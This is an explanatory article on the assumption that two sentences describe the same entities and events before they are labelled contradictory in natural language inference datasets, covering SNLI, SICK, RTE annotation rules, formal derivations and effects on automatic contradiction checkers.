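# The same-event and co-reference assumption in labelling contradictions between texts

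## Why two sentences must be about the same thing before they can contradict

The co-reference assumption is a convention that whoever labels contradictions between two sentences treats both as describing the same people, things and events. Dataset builders need some convention like this because it is rarely clear whether two sentences from different places are about the same thing. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the SNLI collection of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, gives the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean".

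If the two sentences report the same sinking, at least one of them is wrong, and the pair is a contradiction. If they report different sinkings, both can be true and neither has any bearing on the other, so the right label is neutral. The SNLI team's slides, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, present the pair under the question "One event or two?", which the sentences do not give enough information to answer. A pair is reference-ambiguous when its label depends on whether its sentences refer to the same thing and the text does not settle this.

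Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text to judge. For example, the premise might be "The ferry left Dover at noon with forty passengers".

- **Entailment:** "There were people on the ferry." Anyone who accepts the premise should accept this too.
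- **Neutral:** "The ferry reached Calais before two." The premise neither supports this nor rules it out.
- **Contradiction:** "The ferry left Dover empty." The premise rules this out.

Most readers will have assumed that "the ferry" means the same ferry on the same crossing in every sentence. If the hypotheses describe the next day's crossing instead, there is no longer a contradiction. There is no longer an entailment either, since a full boat on Monday guarantees nothing about Tuesday.

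The requirement is much older than the datasets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives Aristotle's law of non-contradiction as the principle that the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same thing, at the same time and in the same respect. A harbour can be frozen in January and open in July without contradiction because the times differ. "Some Greeks are bald" and "Some Greeks aren't bald" are also consistent, because the bald Greeks and the others are different people. Aristotle called such pairs "only verbally opposed". The boat sentences are consistent for much the same reason if "a boat" just means some boat or other.

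NLI annotators also use "contradiction" for two kinds of pairs that logicians distinguish. Logicians call two sentences contradictory only if exactly one of them must be true, as with "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". If the sentences cannot both be true but might both be false, they are contraries. Even if the boat sentences describe the same sinking, they are only contraries, since the boat may have sunk in the Indian Ocean.

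### Entities, events and how they come apart

A referent is the person, thing or event in the world that an expression picks out. Two expressions co-refer when they have the same referent. Wording is a poor guide to co-reference, because different words can share a referent and identical words can have different ones. Bowman and colleagues also discuss "A tourist visited New York" and "A tourist visited the city". This pair is an entailment if the city is New York and neutral if it is some other place. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call the co-reference assumption "reference determinacy" in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. They imagine a premise and a hypothesis that both mention a John Doe. Whether the two texts conflict can depend on whether there is one John Doe or two.

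These are cases of entity co-reference, which concerns people and things. Event co-reference concerns happenings, such as a sinking, a sale or an election. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002), philosophers commonly say that objects exist while events occur, and that objects take part in events. So a sentence about a boat sinking has at least two referents, the boat and the sinking, and a reader can identify one correctly but mistake the other.

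Suppose a boat called the *Marigold* sinks in the Pacific, a salvage crew raises it, and ten years later it sinks again in the Atlantic. "The *Marigold* sank in the Pacific" and "The *Marigold* sank in the Atlantic" are then both true, because they describe different events involving the same entity. Two reports can also describe the same event but refer to different entities. If a tug sinks together with the barge lashed to its side, one newspaper might report that the vessel lost in Tuesday's sinking was a tug and another that it was a barge, and both reports can be accurate. An annotator who checked only the name in the first case, or only the event in the second, would record a spurious contradiction, which is a contradiction label on two texts that can both be true because they concern different referents.

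The kind of co-reference two sentences need in order to contradict each other depends on what they claim. "The *Marigold* was built in Bergen" and "The *Marigold* was built in Oslo" contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, since a boat is ordinarily built once. Two sentences that name different places where it sank contradict each other only if they also refer to the same sinking.

It is hard to decide whether two descriptions concern the same event. Researchers on event co-reference usually compare the participants, time and place. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) treats these as the details that tell similar events apart. Comparing them is sensible for sorting events, but circular for labelling contradictions, because two reports of one event would disagree about the same details. If one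 report describes a sinking in the Pacific and another describes a sinking in the Atlantic, the difference is evidence of a contradiction if there was one sinking, but it is also evidence that there were two. Deciding between these possibilities requires something else, such as a shared name, a shared date, or the knowledge that events of this type are rare.

In *EventFull* (2024), annotators first work out how events relate in time, then consider two mentions for co-reference only if the events occur at the same time. This saves a lot of work and makes sense, since one event cannot happen at two times. But if annotators applied the rule to two news reports that give different dates for the same shipwreck, and took each date at face value, they would treat the reports as describing two wrecks and miss the contradiction over the date.

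Philosophers have also long disagreed about what makes events identical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* introduces the problem with an example. Brutus kills Caesar by stabbing him, and the question is whether the stabbing and the killing are one event or two. Donald Davidson counts Caesar's death and his violent death as one event under two descriptions. Jaegwon Kim defines an event as an object's having a property at a time, so dying and dying violently, being different properties, make different events. Annotators do not have to resolve this, but their work seems to need something closer to Davidson's way of counting. If every difference in description made a different event, two reports would rarely describe the same event and so could rarely contradict each other.

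### Two definitions of contradiction

Two sentences must refer to the same thing to contradict each other. Two definitions are in use for how strongly they must also conflict, and *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) presents both.

On the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, however odd. Even the boat pair arguably fails this test when both sentences describe the same sinking, because the wreck could come to rest across the line that divides the two oceans south of Cape Horn, which would make both sentences true.

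The 2008 paper adopts the looser definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". It does so because people looking for conflicting reports want to see the pairs that a sensible reader would find incompatible, and the strict definition misses many of them. The instructions to annotators, which de Marneffe printed in a longer version of *Finding contradictions in text*, put the definition as a question: given two documents from about the same time, would you think it very unlikely that both passages are true?

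One example in those instructions concerns Shapour Bakhtiar. The first text reports that a court found two men guilty of murdering Bakhtiar and his secretary, "who were found with their throats cut in August 1991". The second says that Bakhtiar died in 1989. Both could be true if the bodies had lain undiscovered for more than eighteen months. The instructions still call the pair a contradiction, on the ground that such a delay is hardly plausible for a man with a secretary.

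In their 2008 paper, de Marneffe and colleagues label their own example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally", a contradiction, while granting that each might have sold a boat to the other. A man dies once, so the Bakhtiar texts can be reconciled only through an unlikely fact about that death, whereas the boat sentences are both true if there were two sales. If they describe a single sale, with one seller and one buyer, they contradict each other even under the strict definition. The looser definition adds the assumption that there was only one sale, which is reasonable because two people seldom sell each other boats.

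The same guess is a poor one for the ocean pair, because boats sink often enough in both oceans that nobody should find it extremely unlikely for both sentences to be true. Without the co-reference assumption, the pair is therefore neutral under the looser definition, as it is under the strict one. With the assumption, it is a contradiction under both, apart from the Cape Horn case. The choice of definition matters a good deal for the Bakhtiar example but hardly at all for the ocean pair, whose label depends on whether we assume co-reference.

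De Marneffe and colleagues accordingly make it a separate requirement that contradictory texts involve the same event. This does not settle what to do when a reader cannot tell whether two texts describe the same event. Annotators of the *PropSegmEnt* dataset had to judge from the surrounding documents whether two texts were about the same thing. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) calls for an exact definition of contradiction for cases where shared reference cannot be assumed.

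### Why automatic checkers depend on the answer

This matters for AI because programs now do much of the checking, and they treat conflict as a sign of error. One common method asks a language model the same question several times and looks for disagreement among the answers, on the theory that a model that is making things up will make up something different each time. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of such fabrications, includes one that works this way, SelfCheckGPT-NLI. It gives an NLI model (a classifier trained on labelled pairs) each sentence of the main answer as a hypothesis and each of the other answers as a premise. It then averages the probability of contradiction for each sentence and uses the highest average as the score for the whole answer. If one answer describes a boat lost in 1912 and another a boat lost in 1956, the score can rise even though every sentence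 is true. Contradiction judgments can also be used in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained models with penalties for several faults, including contradictions within a single answer. Their definition covers only incompatible claims about the same object, value or conclusion under the same conditions, so the penalty is fair only if the judge detects when the object has changed. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids much of the difficulty by testing models on bundles of questions designed to share entities and premises. Sentences in ordinary text may not share them, and there is direct evidence that checkers make mistakes on such text. Chen and colleagues paired the claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal with a retrieved sentence about a company prospecting for rare-earth elements in an unnamed place.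 An NLI model labelled the pair a contradiction. On their benchmark as a whole, most of the contradictions that the NLI models and a prompted language model reported were false, though the benchmark is hard because it contains only pairs for which an earlier NLI model had already predicted entailment or contradiction.

Before anyone can trust a contradiction label, someone must have decided whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. The designer of the dataset might decide this with a written rule, or the person who wrote the hypothesis might decide it with a particular scene in mind. An annotator might have to guess from two lines of text. If nobody decides, the decision may fall to a model that learned from the labels but was never given the rule.

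## The logic of the assumption, and the cost of always or never making it

A reader who decides that two sentences describe the same sinking adds a premise that neither sentence contains. First-order logic, the standard formal language for claims about "some" and "every", shows what this premise is and what else a contradiction needs. In the notation that semanticists call neo-Davidsonian, each event gets a variable of its own, just as each boat does. With ∃ for "there is" and ∧ for "and", the boat pair becomes:

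- ∃x ∃e (boat(x) ∧ sinking(e) ∧ of(e, x) ∧ in(e, Pacific))
- ∃y ∃f (boat(y) ∧ sinking(f) ∧ of(f, y) ∧ in(f, Atlantic))

The Pacific formula states that there is a boat x and a sinking e, that e is a sinking of x, and that e happened in the Pacific. To show that the two formulas are consistent, we only have to describe one situation in which both are true. For example, two boats could sink, one in each ocean, or one boat could sink twice, once in each ocean.

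We cannot add the co-reference assumption by writing "e = f" at the end, because each variable has a meaning only inside its own formula. We first have to name the sinkings. If both sentences are true, some sinking s makes the Pacific sentence true and some sinking t makes the Atlantic sentence true. In the derivation below, ∀ means "for every" and → means "if … then".

1. sinking(s) ∧ in(s, Pacific), from the Pacific sentence.
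2. sinking(t) ∧ in(t, Atlantic), from the Atlantic sentence.
3. s = t, the co-reference assumption.
4. in(s, Atlantic), putting s for t in line 2.
5. ∀e ∀p ∀q (sinking(e) ∧ ocean(p) ∧ ocean(q) ∧ in(e, p) ∧ in(e, q) → p = q). One sinking happens in one ocean.
6. Pacific = Atlantic, from lines 1, 4 and 5, since both are oceans.
7. Pacific ≠ Atlantic, which is a fact of geography and contradicts line 6.

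The contradiction therefore requires three things: a shared referent (line 3), a relation that allows the referent only one value (line 5), and two values that differ (line 7). Without the shared referent, there could be two sinkings. Without the limit to one ocean, a single wreck could lie across the boundary between two. If one report said "the Pacific" and the other "the largest ocean", the values would be the same. Line 5 has to mention oceans rather than places in general, because a boat that sinks off Chile also sinks in the Pacific, so reports giving those two locations are consistent.

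The derivation assumes that both sentences describe the same sinking. It never uses the premise that they concern the same boat, which would not be enough to establish a single sinking.

### When the same entity is enough

For other claims, such as where a boat was built, we only need the entity to be the same. These claims use functional relations, which give each subject one value. Early work on finding contradictions on the Web relied on such relations. Place of birth is another example, so "Maria Lund was born in Graz" and "Maria Lund was born in Linz" contradict each other if both are about the same Maria Lund. Each sentence still mentions an event, but a person is born only once, so we can deduce event co-reference from the identity of the person instead of assuming it.

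"The minister visited Lagos" and "The minister visited Nairobi" can both be true of the same minister, since she may have made two visits. They conflict only if they describe the same visit, and only if a visit means a stay in one city rather than a tour of several. If the texts state a time, they can conflict without describing the same visit. For example, a text that puts the minister in Lagos at noon on 3 May conflicts with one that puts her in Nairobi at the same moment, because a person can't be in two cities at once.

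Two sentences can contradict each other without a functional relation if one negates the other. "The minister visited Lagos in May" and "The minister did not visit Lagos in May" are contradictory however many visits ministers make, provided that both sentences refer to the same minister and the same May.

### Never assuming co-reference

Bowman and colleagues wanted every pair to have a single correct label, and concluded that labellers must assume co-reference for every pair in a dataset or for none. They argued that if labellers never assume that events co-refer, the only contradictions left will be between sentences that make "broad universal assertions". This is nearly right for the picture captions they used, but too strong as a general claim.

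Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, considered the same policy while correcting the labels of SICK, a collection of nearly 10,000 sentence pairs made from captions. They noticed that a pair remains a contradiction when one sentence contains "a man" and the other contains "there is no man" or "nobody", as in "A man is chopping a tree trunk with an axe" and "There is no man chopping a log with an axe". These sentences contradict each other whichever man the first one describes, because "there is no man" covers all men.

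One could defend Bowman and colleagues because "there is no man chopping a log" is logically a universal claim, which says of every man that he is not chopping one. But the sentence about the tree trunk instead claims that something exists, and contradictions often need a sentence of that sort. For example, the universal claims "Every boat in the harbour leaks" and "No boat in the harbour leaks" are both true in standard logic if the harbour has no boats.

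The log pair also depends on a smaller assumption about reference. Somebody who says that there is no man chopping a log usually means that there is none here and now, rather than none anywhere on Earth. On that reading, the pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same place and time. A labeller who refused to assume even this could not label the pair a contradiction, unless the speaker meant the whole world.

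Names provide a clearer counterexample. "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was born in Brooklyn" and "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was born in Boston" contradict each other, and neither is a universal claim. The policy that Bowman and colleagues describe drops the co-reference assumption only for events, so both sentences are still about the same person, who can only have been born once. A stricter policy would drop the assumption for people too, since two texts can mention different John Does. That would be consistent, but it would conflict with how people read, since hardly anyone who reads two texts about Ruth Bader Ginsburg wonders whether they mean two women.

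Some descriptions also pick out a single event without the assumption. "The first Moon landing took place in 1969" and "The first Moon landing took place in 1971" must be about the same event, because only one landing can be first. Chen and colleagues draw the boundary better than Bowman and colleagues did. In their view, the contradictions that remain without the assumption involve functional relations that are universally true or false, such as facts about an entity. This includes a person's birthplace but excludes their employer and age, which change.

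How many contradictions the never policy removes depends on the text. SICK contains no named people or places, so its sentences cannot contradict each other about where a named person was born, and Kalouli and colleagues judged the "there is no" pattern uncommon. They rejected the policy because it would have relabelled most of the pairs they were correcting as neutral. Many more contradictions would remain in news reports or encyclopedia articles, which are full of names and dates.

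#### What happens to entailment

The policy also changes entailment labels, as with the premise "A tourist visited New York" and the hypothesis "A tourist visited the city". In the notation above, the premise supplies a visit v with to(v, New York), and the hypothesis requires a visit v with to(v, c), where c is the city the writer had in mind. The hypothesis follows by substitution if c = New York, but not without that identity.

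But this entailment requires much less co-reference than the boat contradiction does. The hypothesis is true as long as some tourist made some visit, so the tourist and visit in the premise are enough, whether or not the writer of the hypothesis had the same tourist in mind. If we replace "the city" with "a city", the entailment requires no assumption about reference, only the knowledge that New York is a city.

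Chen and colleagues apply their boundary to entailment as well as contradiction, but it seems too strict for entailment. "A tourist visited New York" entails "Somebody visited New York" although visiting is not a functional relation. Never assuming co-reference therefore removes most contradictions between captions but leaves many entailments. The entailments it removes are mainly those whose hypotheses contain "the", "she" or another expression that needs a particular referent.

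### Always assuming co-reference

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the opposite policy, always assuming that the events co-refer, by pairing a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court with "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Under this policy, the pair is a contradiction. That label sounds absurd, but it follows by the same derivation as for the boats. Let s be the appointment and t the lunch. The policy adds s = t, so one event is both an appointment to the Supreme Court and the eating of a sandwich. An event is ordinarily of one kind or the other, so no event is both, and the sentences cannot both be true. The conflict here is over the kind of event instead of the ocean.

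If annotators always assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost any two sentences about different kinds of event count as contradictory, including "A dog is barking" and "A man is asleep". A pair is neutral only if the hypothesis adds something that could be true of the same event, such as that the barking was loud.

A milder version assumes that the two sentences describe the same scene, which may contain several events. The dog can then bark while the man sleeps, and the pair is neutral. SNLI's writers worked under something like this assumption, since each wrote about a single photograph. It can still produce surprising labels. All five annotators labelled the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road" a contradiction. Chen and colleagues point out that this label holds only if both things happen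 on the same road at the same time, since a road with a crowd beside it is not lonely. Otherwise the pair is neutral.

A policy of always assuming co-reference also needs a rule for deciding which things to treat as the same when a sentence mentions more than one. Suppose the premise is "A dog is chasing a cat" and the hypothesis is "A cat is chasing a dog". If a labeller matches the animals by kind, there is one dog and one cat, and the sentences conflict if there is only one chase. If the labeller matches them by role, the chaser would have to be both a dog and a cat. The label is contradiction either way. With "A woman is chasing a cat" and "A dog is chasing a woman", however, matching by kind gives a woman who may be both chasing and chased, which is neutral, while matching by role gives a contradiction.

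### Assuming it unless something counts against it

The obvious compromise is to assume co-reference by default and drop the assumption when there is evidence for two referents. How a pair of texts is labelled then depends on what counts as evidence.

The policy must treat a disagreement between two texts as only weak evidence that they describe different events, or it would discard the contradictions it was supposed to keep. It must also give little weight to the word "a". Kalouli and colleagues observe that an indefinite phrase normally introduces a new referent, so "a boat" in one sentence and "a boat" in another would ordinarily suggest two boats. Captions are full of such phrases, so giving "a" its normal weight in a caption dataset would amount to never making the assumption.

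The main thing left to go on is how similar the sentences are in other respects, and Kalouli and colleagues used this. They assumed shared entities and events whether the articles were definite or indefinite, but only for sentences with a single verb and its arguments, and only when the two sentences were close in meaning. "A large green ball is missing a potato" and "A large green ball is hitting a potato" met these conditions, so they called the pair a contradiction. "A man is eating a banana" and "The man is not eating a banana by a tree" were not close enough, because nothing indicates that the man eating the banana is near a tree. Even if he is the same man, he could be eating it somewhere else. They conceded that closeness of meaning is hard to define and may vary between annotators, so they began by correcting the same pairs together until their judgments were similar enough.

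Surrounding documents, which the raters for *PropSegmEnt* had, are better evidence than two bare sentences, but many datasets have none to show.

The right default also depends on how often the pairs in a collection share their referents. Assuming co-reference is reasonable if each hypothesis was written about the same photograph as the premise, but not if a search engine found the premises. Chen and colleagues expected most of the passages they retrieved to be unrelated to the entity or event in the claim. Suppose that p is the probability that the sentences share a referent, judged without the disputed detail, and that a spurious contradiction does k times as much harm as a missed one. Assuming co-reference then risks an expected harm of k(1 − p), and not assuming it risks p, so the assumption is worth making when p is greater than k/(k + 1). This threshold is one half if the two mistakes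 are equally bad, and nine tenths if a spurious contradiction is nine times worse. Labellers will rarely know p precisely, but the formula suggests that a default suited to captions should not carry over unchanged to retrieved text.

### How one system encoded the assumption

Beltagy, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models*, had to put the assumption in a form a program could apply. Their system translates both sentences into formulas of the kind shown above and adds weighted rules about word meanings. It then calculates how probable the hypothesis and its negation each are, given the premise. The system labels the pair an entailment if only the hypothesis is likely, a contradiction if only the negation is likely, and neutral if the two probabilities are similar.

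Their example is the premise "An ogre does not snore" and the hypothesis "An ogre snores". The negation of the hypothesis is "No ogre snores". The premise is about only one ogre, so it does not establish this, and without further help the system cannot infer a contradiction. The repair takes three steps, written here with ¬ for "not".

1. Replace "there is an ogre" in the premise with an invented name, O. This gives ogre(O) ∧ ¬∃y (agent(y, O) ∧ snore(y)), which says that O is an ogre and that there is no snoring by O.
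2. Negate the hypothesis: ¬∃x ∃y (ogre(x) ∧ agent(y, x) ∧ snore(y)), or "No ogre snores".
3. Put O in place of x in the negated hypothesis: ¬∃y (ogre(O) ∧ agent(y, O) ∧ snore(y)). The formula no longer concerns every ogre. It says only that O does not snore, which the premise already states.

Invented names such as O, or s and t in the boat derivation, are called Skolem constants. Using the same constant in both formulas is the co-reference assumption. Giving the second ogre its own constant would not have left open whether the two ogres are the same, because the system's probabilistic logic treats different constants as different objects.

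Beltagy and colleagues wrote a rule for deciding when to reuse a constant, which covers both entities and events. Two items co-refer if they differ in polarity, meaning that only one is under a negation, and either share a lemma (the dictionary form of a word) or are connected by an inference rule. In the journal version, they clarify that the rule compares the premise with the *negated* hypothesis. "Ogre" is outside the negation in the premise and inside it in "No ogre snores", so the ogres co-refer. "Snore" is under a negation in both, so the snorings do not co-refer, which is sensible because the premise contains no snoring to identify. Inference rules extend co-reference to different words, such as "monster" and "ogre" in "A monster does not snore" and "An ogre snores", or the loving and the hating in "An ogre loves a princess" and "An ogre hates a princess".

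This is closer to a default than to the always policy. It would not treat the Ginsburg pair as the same event, since an appointment and a lunch share no lemma and no sensible rule connects them. But it never checks for evidence of two referents, so it would presumably treat two warehouse fires reported in different newspapers as one event because both reports contain the word "fire".

Adding the co-reference rule raised accuracy on SICK's test set from 71.7% to 73.4%, a gain of about 84 of the 4,927 pairs. Accuracy on the training set also rose by 1.7 points. The system had few rules about word meaning then, so the co-reference rule would have had trouble matching different words, and it might have contributed more later. Beltagy and colleagues kept it in every later version, up to the best one at 85.1%, but did not report how that version performed without it. SICK also suits the rule unusually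 well. In most of its contradictions one of the two sentences is negated, so once the rule treats the people and things in the two sentences as the same, the system doesn't need to know which descriptions of an event are incompatible.

However, SICK's labels do not follow the policy of always making the assumption. Beltagy and colleagues mention the pair "A man is cutting a tomato" and "A woman is cutting a tomato", which SICK does not label as a contradiction. The pair would have to be a contradiction if the same person were cutting in both sentences.

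### Swapping the sentences

Whichever policy a dataset adopts, checking whether contradiction labels stay the same when the two sentences are swapped is a simple way to test whether its annotators followed it. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the strict, possible-worlds definition of contradiction, under which the order of the sentences doesn't matter, because if A and B cannot both be true, then B and A cannot both be true.

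If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. This still holds under a fixed policy about reference, because the policy only adds identities such as s = t, which are equivalent to t = s. When a pair is labelled a contradiction in one order and neutral in the other, either annotators assumed co-reference in only one order or one of the labels is wrong. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva found hundreds of such pairs in SICK.

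A careful annotator can still shift between assuming co-reference and not assuming it. In English, "the man" after "a man" usually refers to the man already mentioned, whereas "a man" after "the man" suggests somebody new. An annotator who follows these habits will assume co-reference in the first order but not in the second. Each label then makes sense on its own, but the labels as a set do not follow a fixed policy.

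The argument also requires defining contradiction by whether both sentences can be true. It would fail if "contradiction" meant that someone who reads the premise should think the hypothesis is probably false. Suppose the premise is "Anna bought a lottery ticket" and the hypothesis is "Anna won the jackpot with the ticket she bought". Given the premise, the hypothesis is almost certainly false, so the pair would count as a contradiction. If the sentences were swapped, the pair would be an entailment, even though both sentences still referred to the same Anna and the same ticket.

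The lottery pair should not count as a contradiction, because buying a ticket makes winning more likely. A better probabilistic definition would measure how much one sentence lowers the probability of the other. The usual measure is P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), which is below one when each sentence makes the other less likely. Swapping A and B doesn't change its value, so contradiction is symmetric again. It is also symmetric under de Marneffe and colleagues' looser definition, on which two texts contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together.

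Symmetric labels can still be wrong. An annotator who always assumed that events co-refer would label the Ginsburg pair a contradiction in both orders and pass the test.

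## How early contradiction detection came to require a shared event

Researchers were using programs to look for contradictions several years before anyone wrote down what two texts must share to contradict each other. In 2003, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues at PARC, a research laboratory in Palo Alto, proposed testing text-understanding programs on whether they could detect entailments and contradictions. In *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, they gave the example of "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing". They argued that anyone who misses this contradiction cannot have understood the sentences.

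Both sentences contain the phrase "the Najaf suicide bombing", which suggests that there was only one, so the question of reference is easy to overlook. If Najaf had suffered two such bombings, both sentences could be true. Condoravdi and colleagues wrote that entailment and contradiction "presuppose shared subject matter", and they listed deciding whether two texts are about the same things among the technical obstacles. They then set that problem aside to work on another obstacle, the logic of verbs such as "cause" and "prevent".

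The prototype built by Condoravdi and colleagues needed a policy on co-reference. It compared tips that engineers had written about repairing printers and photocopiers. A statistical filter used the words in each document to pick out pairs that probably overlapped in content. The program then applied what the researchers called "a charitable form of reference resolution". Whenever a clause or situation in one document could be the same as one in the other, the program assumed that it was and looked for conflicts on that basis.

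Assuming by default that two texts describe the same thing probably does little harm with repair tips. A tip usually describes a fault that recurs in many machines of one model, so two tips that recommend opposite repairs conflict even if the engineers were working on different machines. Condoravdi and colleagues noted that the tips refer to concrete events and individuals less than news reports do. Under the same assumption, any two bombings in the news would count as one unless the reports made that impossible. Condoravdi and colleagues reported no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how often the assumption led to errors on the tips.

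### Why early test data could ignore reference

Much of the work that followed used data from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions in which programs decided, yes or no, whether a short premise entailed a one-sentence hypothesis. Contradictory and irrelevant hypotheses both counted as "no", so nobody had to decide whether an unsupported hypothesis was about the same event as the premise. De Marneffe and colleagues later gave this as the reason co-reference between events had received so little attention. The issue became pressing only when researchers began to separate contradictions from the other "no" cases.

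According to de Marneffe and colleagues, *Negation, Contrast and Contradiction in Text Processing* (Harabagiu, Hickl and Lacatusu, 2006) reported the first experimental results on contradiction. Harabagiu's team created contradictions by taking pairs from the second RTE collection in which the premise entailed the hypothesis, and negating the hypothesis. They also negated hypotheses in other pairs without creating contradictions, so that a program could not succeed by spotting the word "not". For a second collection, they reworded the negated sentences to remove the negation, turning "A hunger strike was not attempted" into "A hunger strike was called off". Their system reached 75.63% accuracy on the first collection, in which half the pairs were contradictions, and 62.55% on the second.

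This method settles the question of reference in advance. If a premise entails that somebody attempted a hunger strike, it contradicts the claim that nobody did, whichever strike is meant. "A hunger strike was not attempted" can also mean that one particular planned strike did not go ahead. On that reading, the pair conflicts only if the premise concerns the same strike, but a hypothesis that started out as a consequence of the premise is naturally read as being about the same strike. A program could therefore do well on this data without being able to tell one event from another.

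### Written rules for annotators

De Marneffe and colleagues instead labelled the existing RTE pairs, without altering the sentences. They found 80 contradictions among the 800 pairs in the development set for the third challenge (RTE-3), which researchers used to build their systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) labelled the challenge's test set for a pilot task in which programs chose between "yes" for entailment, "no" for contradiction and "unknown" for the rest. Voorhees (2008) reported on this task in *Contradictions and Justifications*. NIST's assessors followed the instructions that de Marneffe and colleagues had written, which contain separate rules for noun phrases and for events.

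Annotators were to treat compatible noun phrases as co-referent "in the absence of clear countervailing evidence". In the example, the premise is about a woman who stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch Germany's last match of the Euro 2004 football championship, and the hypothesis is that a woman passionately wanted to watch the championship. De Marneffe and colleagues conceded that these need not be the same woman, but they counted the pair as a contradiction because they thought a reader who saw the sentences together would probably assume that they were. The same rule applied to days, so annotators were to assume that "Thursday" in both texts meant the same Thursday.

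The instructions call event co-reference "more subtle". If two descriptions seem to overlap, annotators should first assume they concern the same context. For example, if other details make it clear that two texts describe the same meeting, but one puts it in Greece and the other in Italy, the texts contradict each other. Annotators should also consider how common such events are. In one pair, the premise is that "another suicide bomb blast" killed five people at a police station in Mosul, and the hypothesis is that a car bomb killed five people outside a police station south of Baghdad. De Marneffe and colleagues labelled this pair "unknown" because nothing required a reader to treat the two explosions as the same event.

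They more readily assumed a single event when the texts described a ferry accident, labelling as a contradiction a premise about a ferry collision "that claimed at least 28 lives" and the hypothesis "100 or more people lost their lives in a ferry sinking". Even if both texts describe the same accident, "at least 28" does not rule out 100. The label also assumes that the reports date from about the same time, since rescuers may know of 28 deaths on one day and 100 a few days later.

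Changing death tolls are common outside the RTE data. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and other sources, and mismatched numbers or dates accounted for 29% of them, compared with 8.8% in the RTE-3 development set. They suggested that many real contradictions arise because people learn more about an event over time. Two reports of the same event can therefore disagree even though each was accurate when it appeared. To judge whether a source made a mistake, an annotator needs to know the date of the report as well as which event it describes.

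Some pairs labelled as contradictions also do not meet the requirement that contradictory texts "must involve the same event". In one listed contradiction, the premise says that Microsoft Israel, one of the company's earliest foreign branches, was founded in 1989, and the hypothesis says that Microsoft was established in 1989. These are the foundings of two organisations, and they conflict because companies seldom open branches abroad in the year they start. The contradictory claims that "Capital punishment is a catalyst for more crime" and that it is a deterrent describe no particular event. The word "context" in the instructions fits the examples better. The texts have to concern a situation in which the truth of one bears on the truth of the other, and for accidents, attacks and meetings this usually means a single event.

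Labellers mostly agreed when using these rules. De Marneffe and colleagues labelled the RTE-3 test set separately from NIST and obtained a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Since both groups worked from the same guidelines, this is evidence that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that they would have chosen the same rules themselves.

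### Conflicting reports that are both true

De Marneffe and colleagues also labelled some pairs as contradictions although both sentences can easily be true. Their example concerns Jean Charles de Menezes, whom police shot dead at Stockwell underground station in London in 2005. One text says that according to eyewitnesses he "had jumped over the turnstile". The other says that leaked documents suggest he "walked casually into the subway station". Both sentences can be true because each only reports what a source indicated, but the reported claims conflict. De Marneffe and colleagues called this an "embedded contradiction".

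De Marneffe and colleagues presented this as a disagreement with Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, who had asked in *Local Textual Inference* (2005) whether inferences of this kind could be defined. There is a good logical case for leaving such pairs out, because reporting a claim is not the same as asserting it, and a newspaper that prints both accounts has not contradicted itself. The case for including them is practical. An analyst comparing accounts of the shooting would want to find this pair even though both reports are accurate about their sources. In another example from De Marneffe and colleagues, John thinks he is incompetent, while his boss believes that John isn't being given a chance. They wanted a system to notice the clash even though both sentences can be true.

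The practical case is persuasive for that use, but it doesn't fit their own definition, under which contradictory sentences are extremely unlikely to be true together. *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, a later paper by de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, changed the wording to "extremely unlikely to be considered true simultaneously" and explicitly included differences of opinion. Their instructions had limited the category to reports "stated as facts". The de Menezes pair fits that limit poorly, because the documents only "suggest" how he entered.

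Including these pairs also changes which events must be the same. The eyewitnesses' statement and the leak are separate events, but both texts describe de Menezes entering the station. An annotator therefore has to look past "said" and "suggest" to see that the accounts concern one event.

### The event filter

De Marneffe and colleagues built the same-event requirement into a program as well as the labels. Their system first parses each sentence into a graph that links every word to the word it depends on, usually with the main verb at the root. It then aligns the graphs by matching each word in the hypothesis with a word in the premise, or with nothing. For example, given a premise about several troops killed in an ambush and the hypothesis "Thirteen soldiers lost their lives in the ambush", it pairs "soldiers" with "troops", "thirteen" with "several" and "lost" with "killed". The last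 stage checks for signs of conflict, such as negations, antonyms and mismatched numbers.

Without a check in between, that last stage would find conflicts between unrelated sentences. De Marneffe and colleagues illustrated this with a premise describing a moon of Pluto as about 25 miles across and the hypothesis that the moon Titan has a diameter of 5,100 km. The diameters differ, but they belong to different moons. The size of the difference is good evidence that the texts describe two moons, since 25 miles is about 40 km and nobody measuring Titan would be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The system could not use such evidence and instead checked for a shared event in two other ways.

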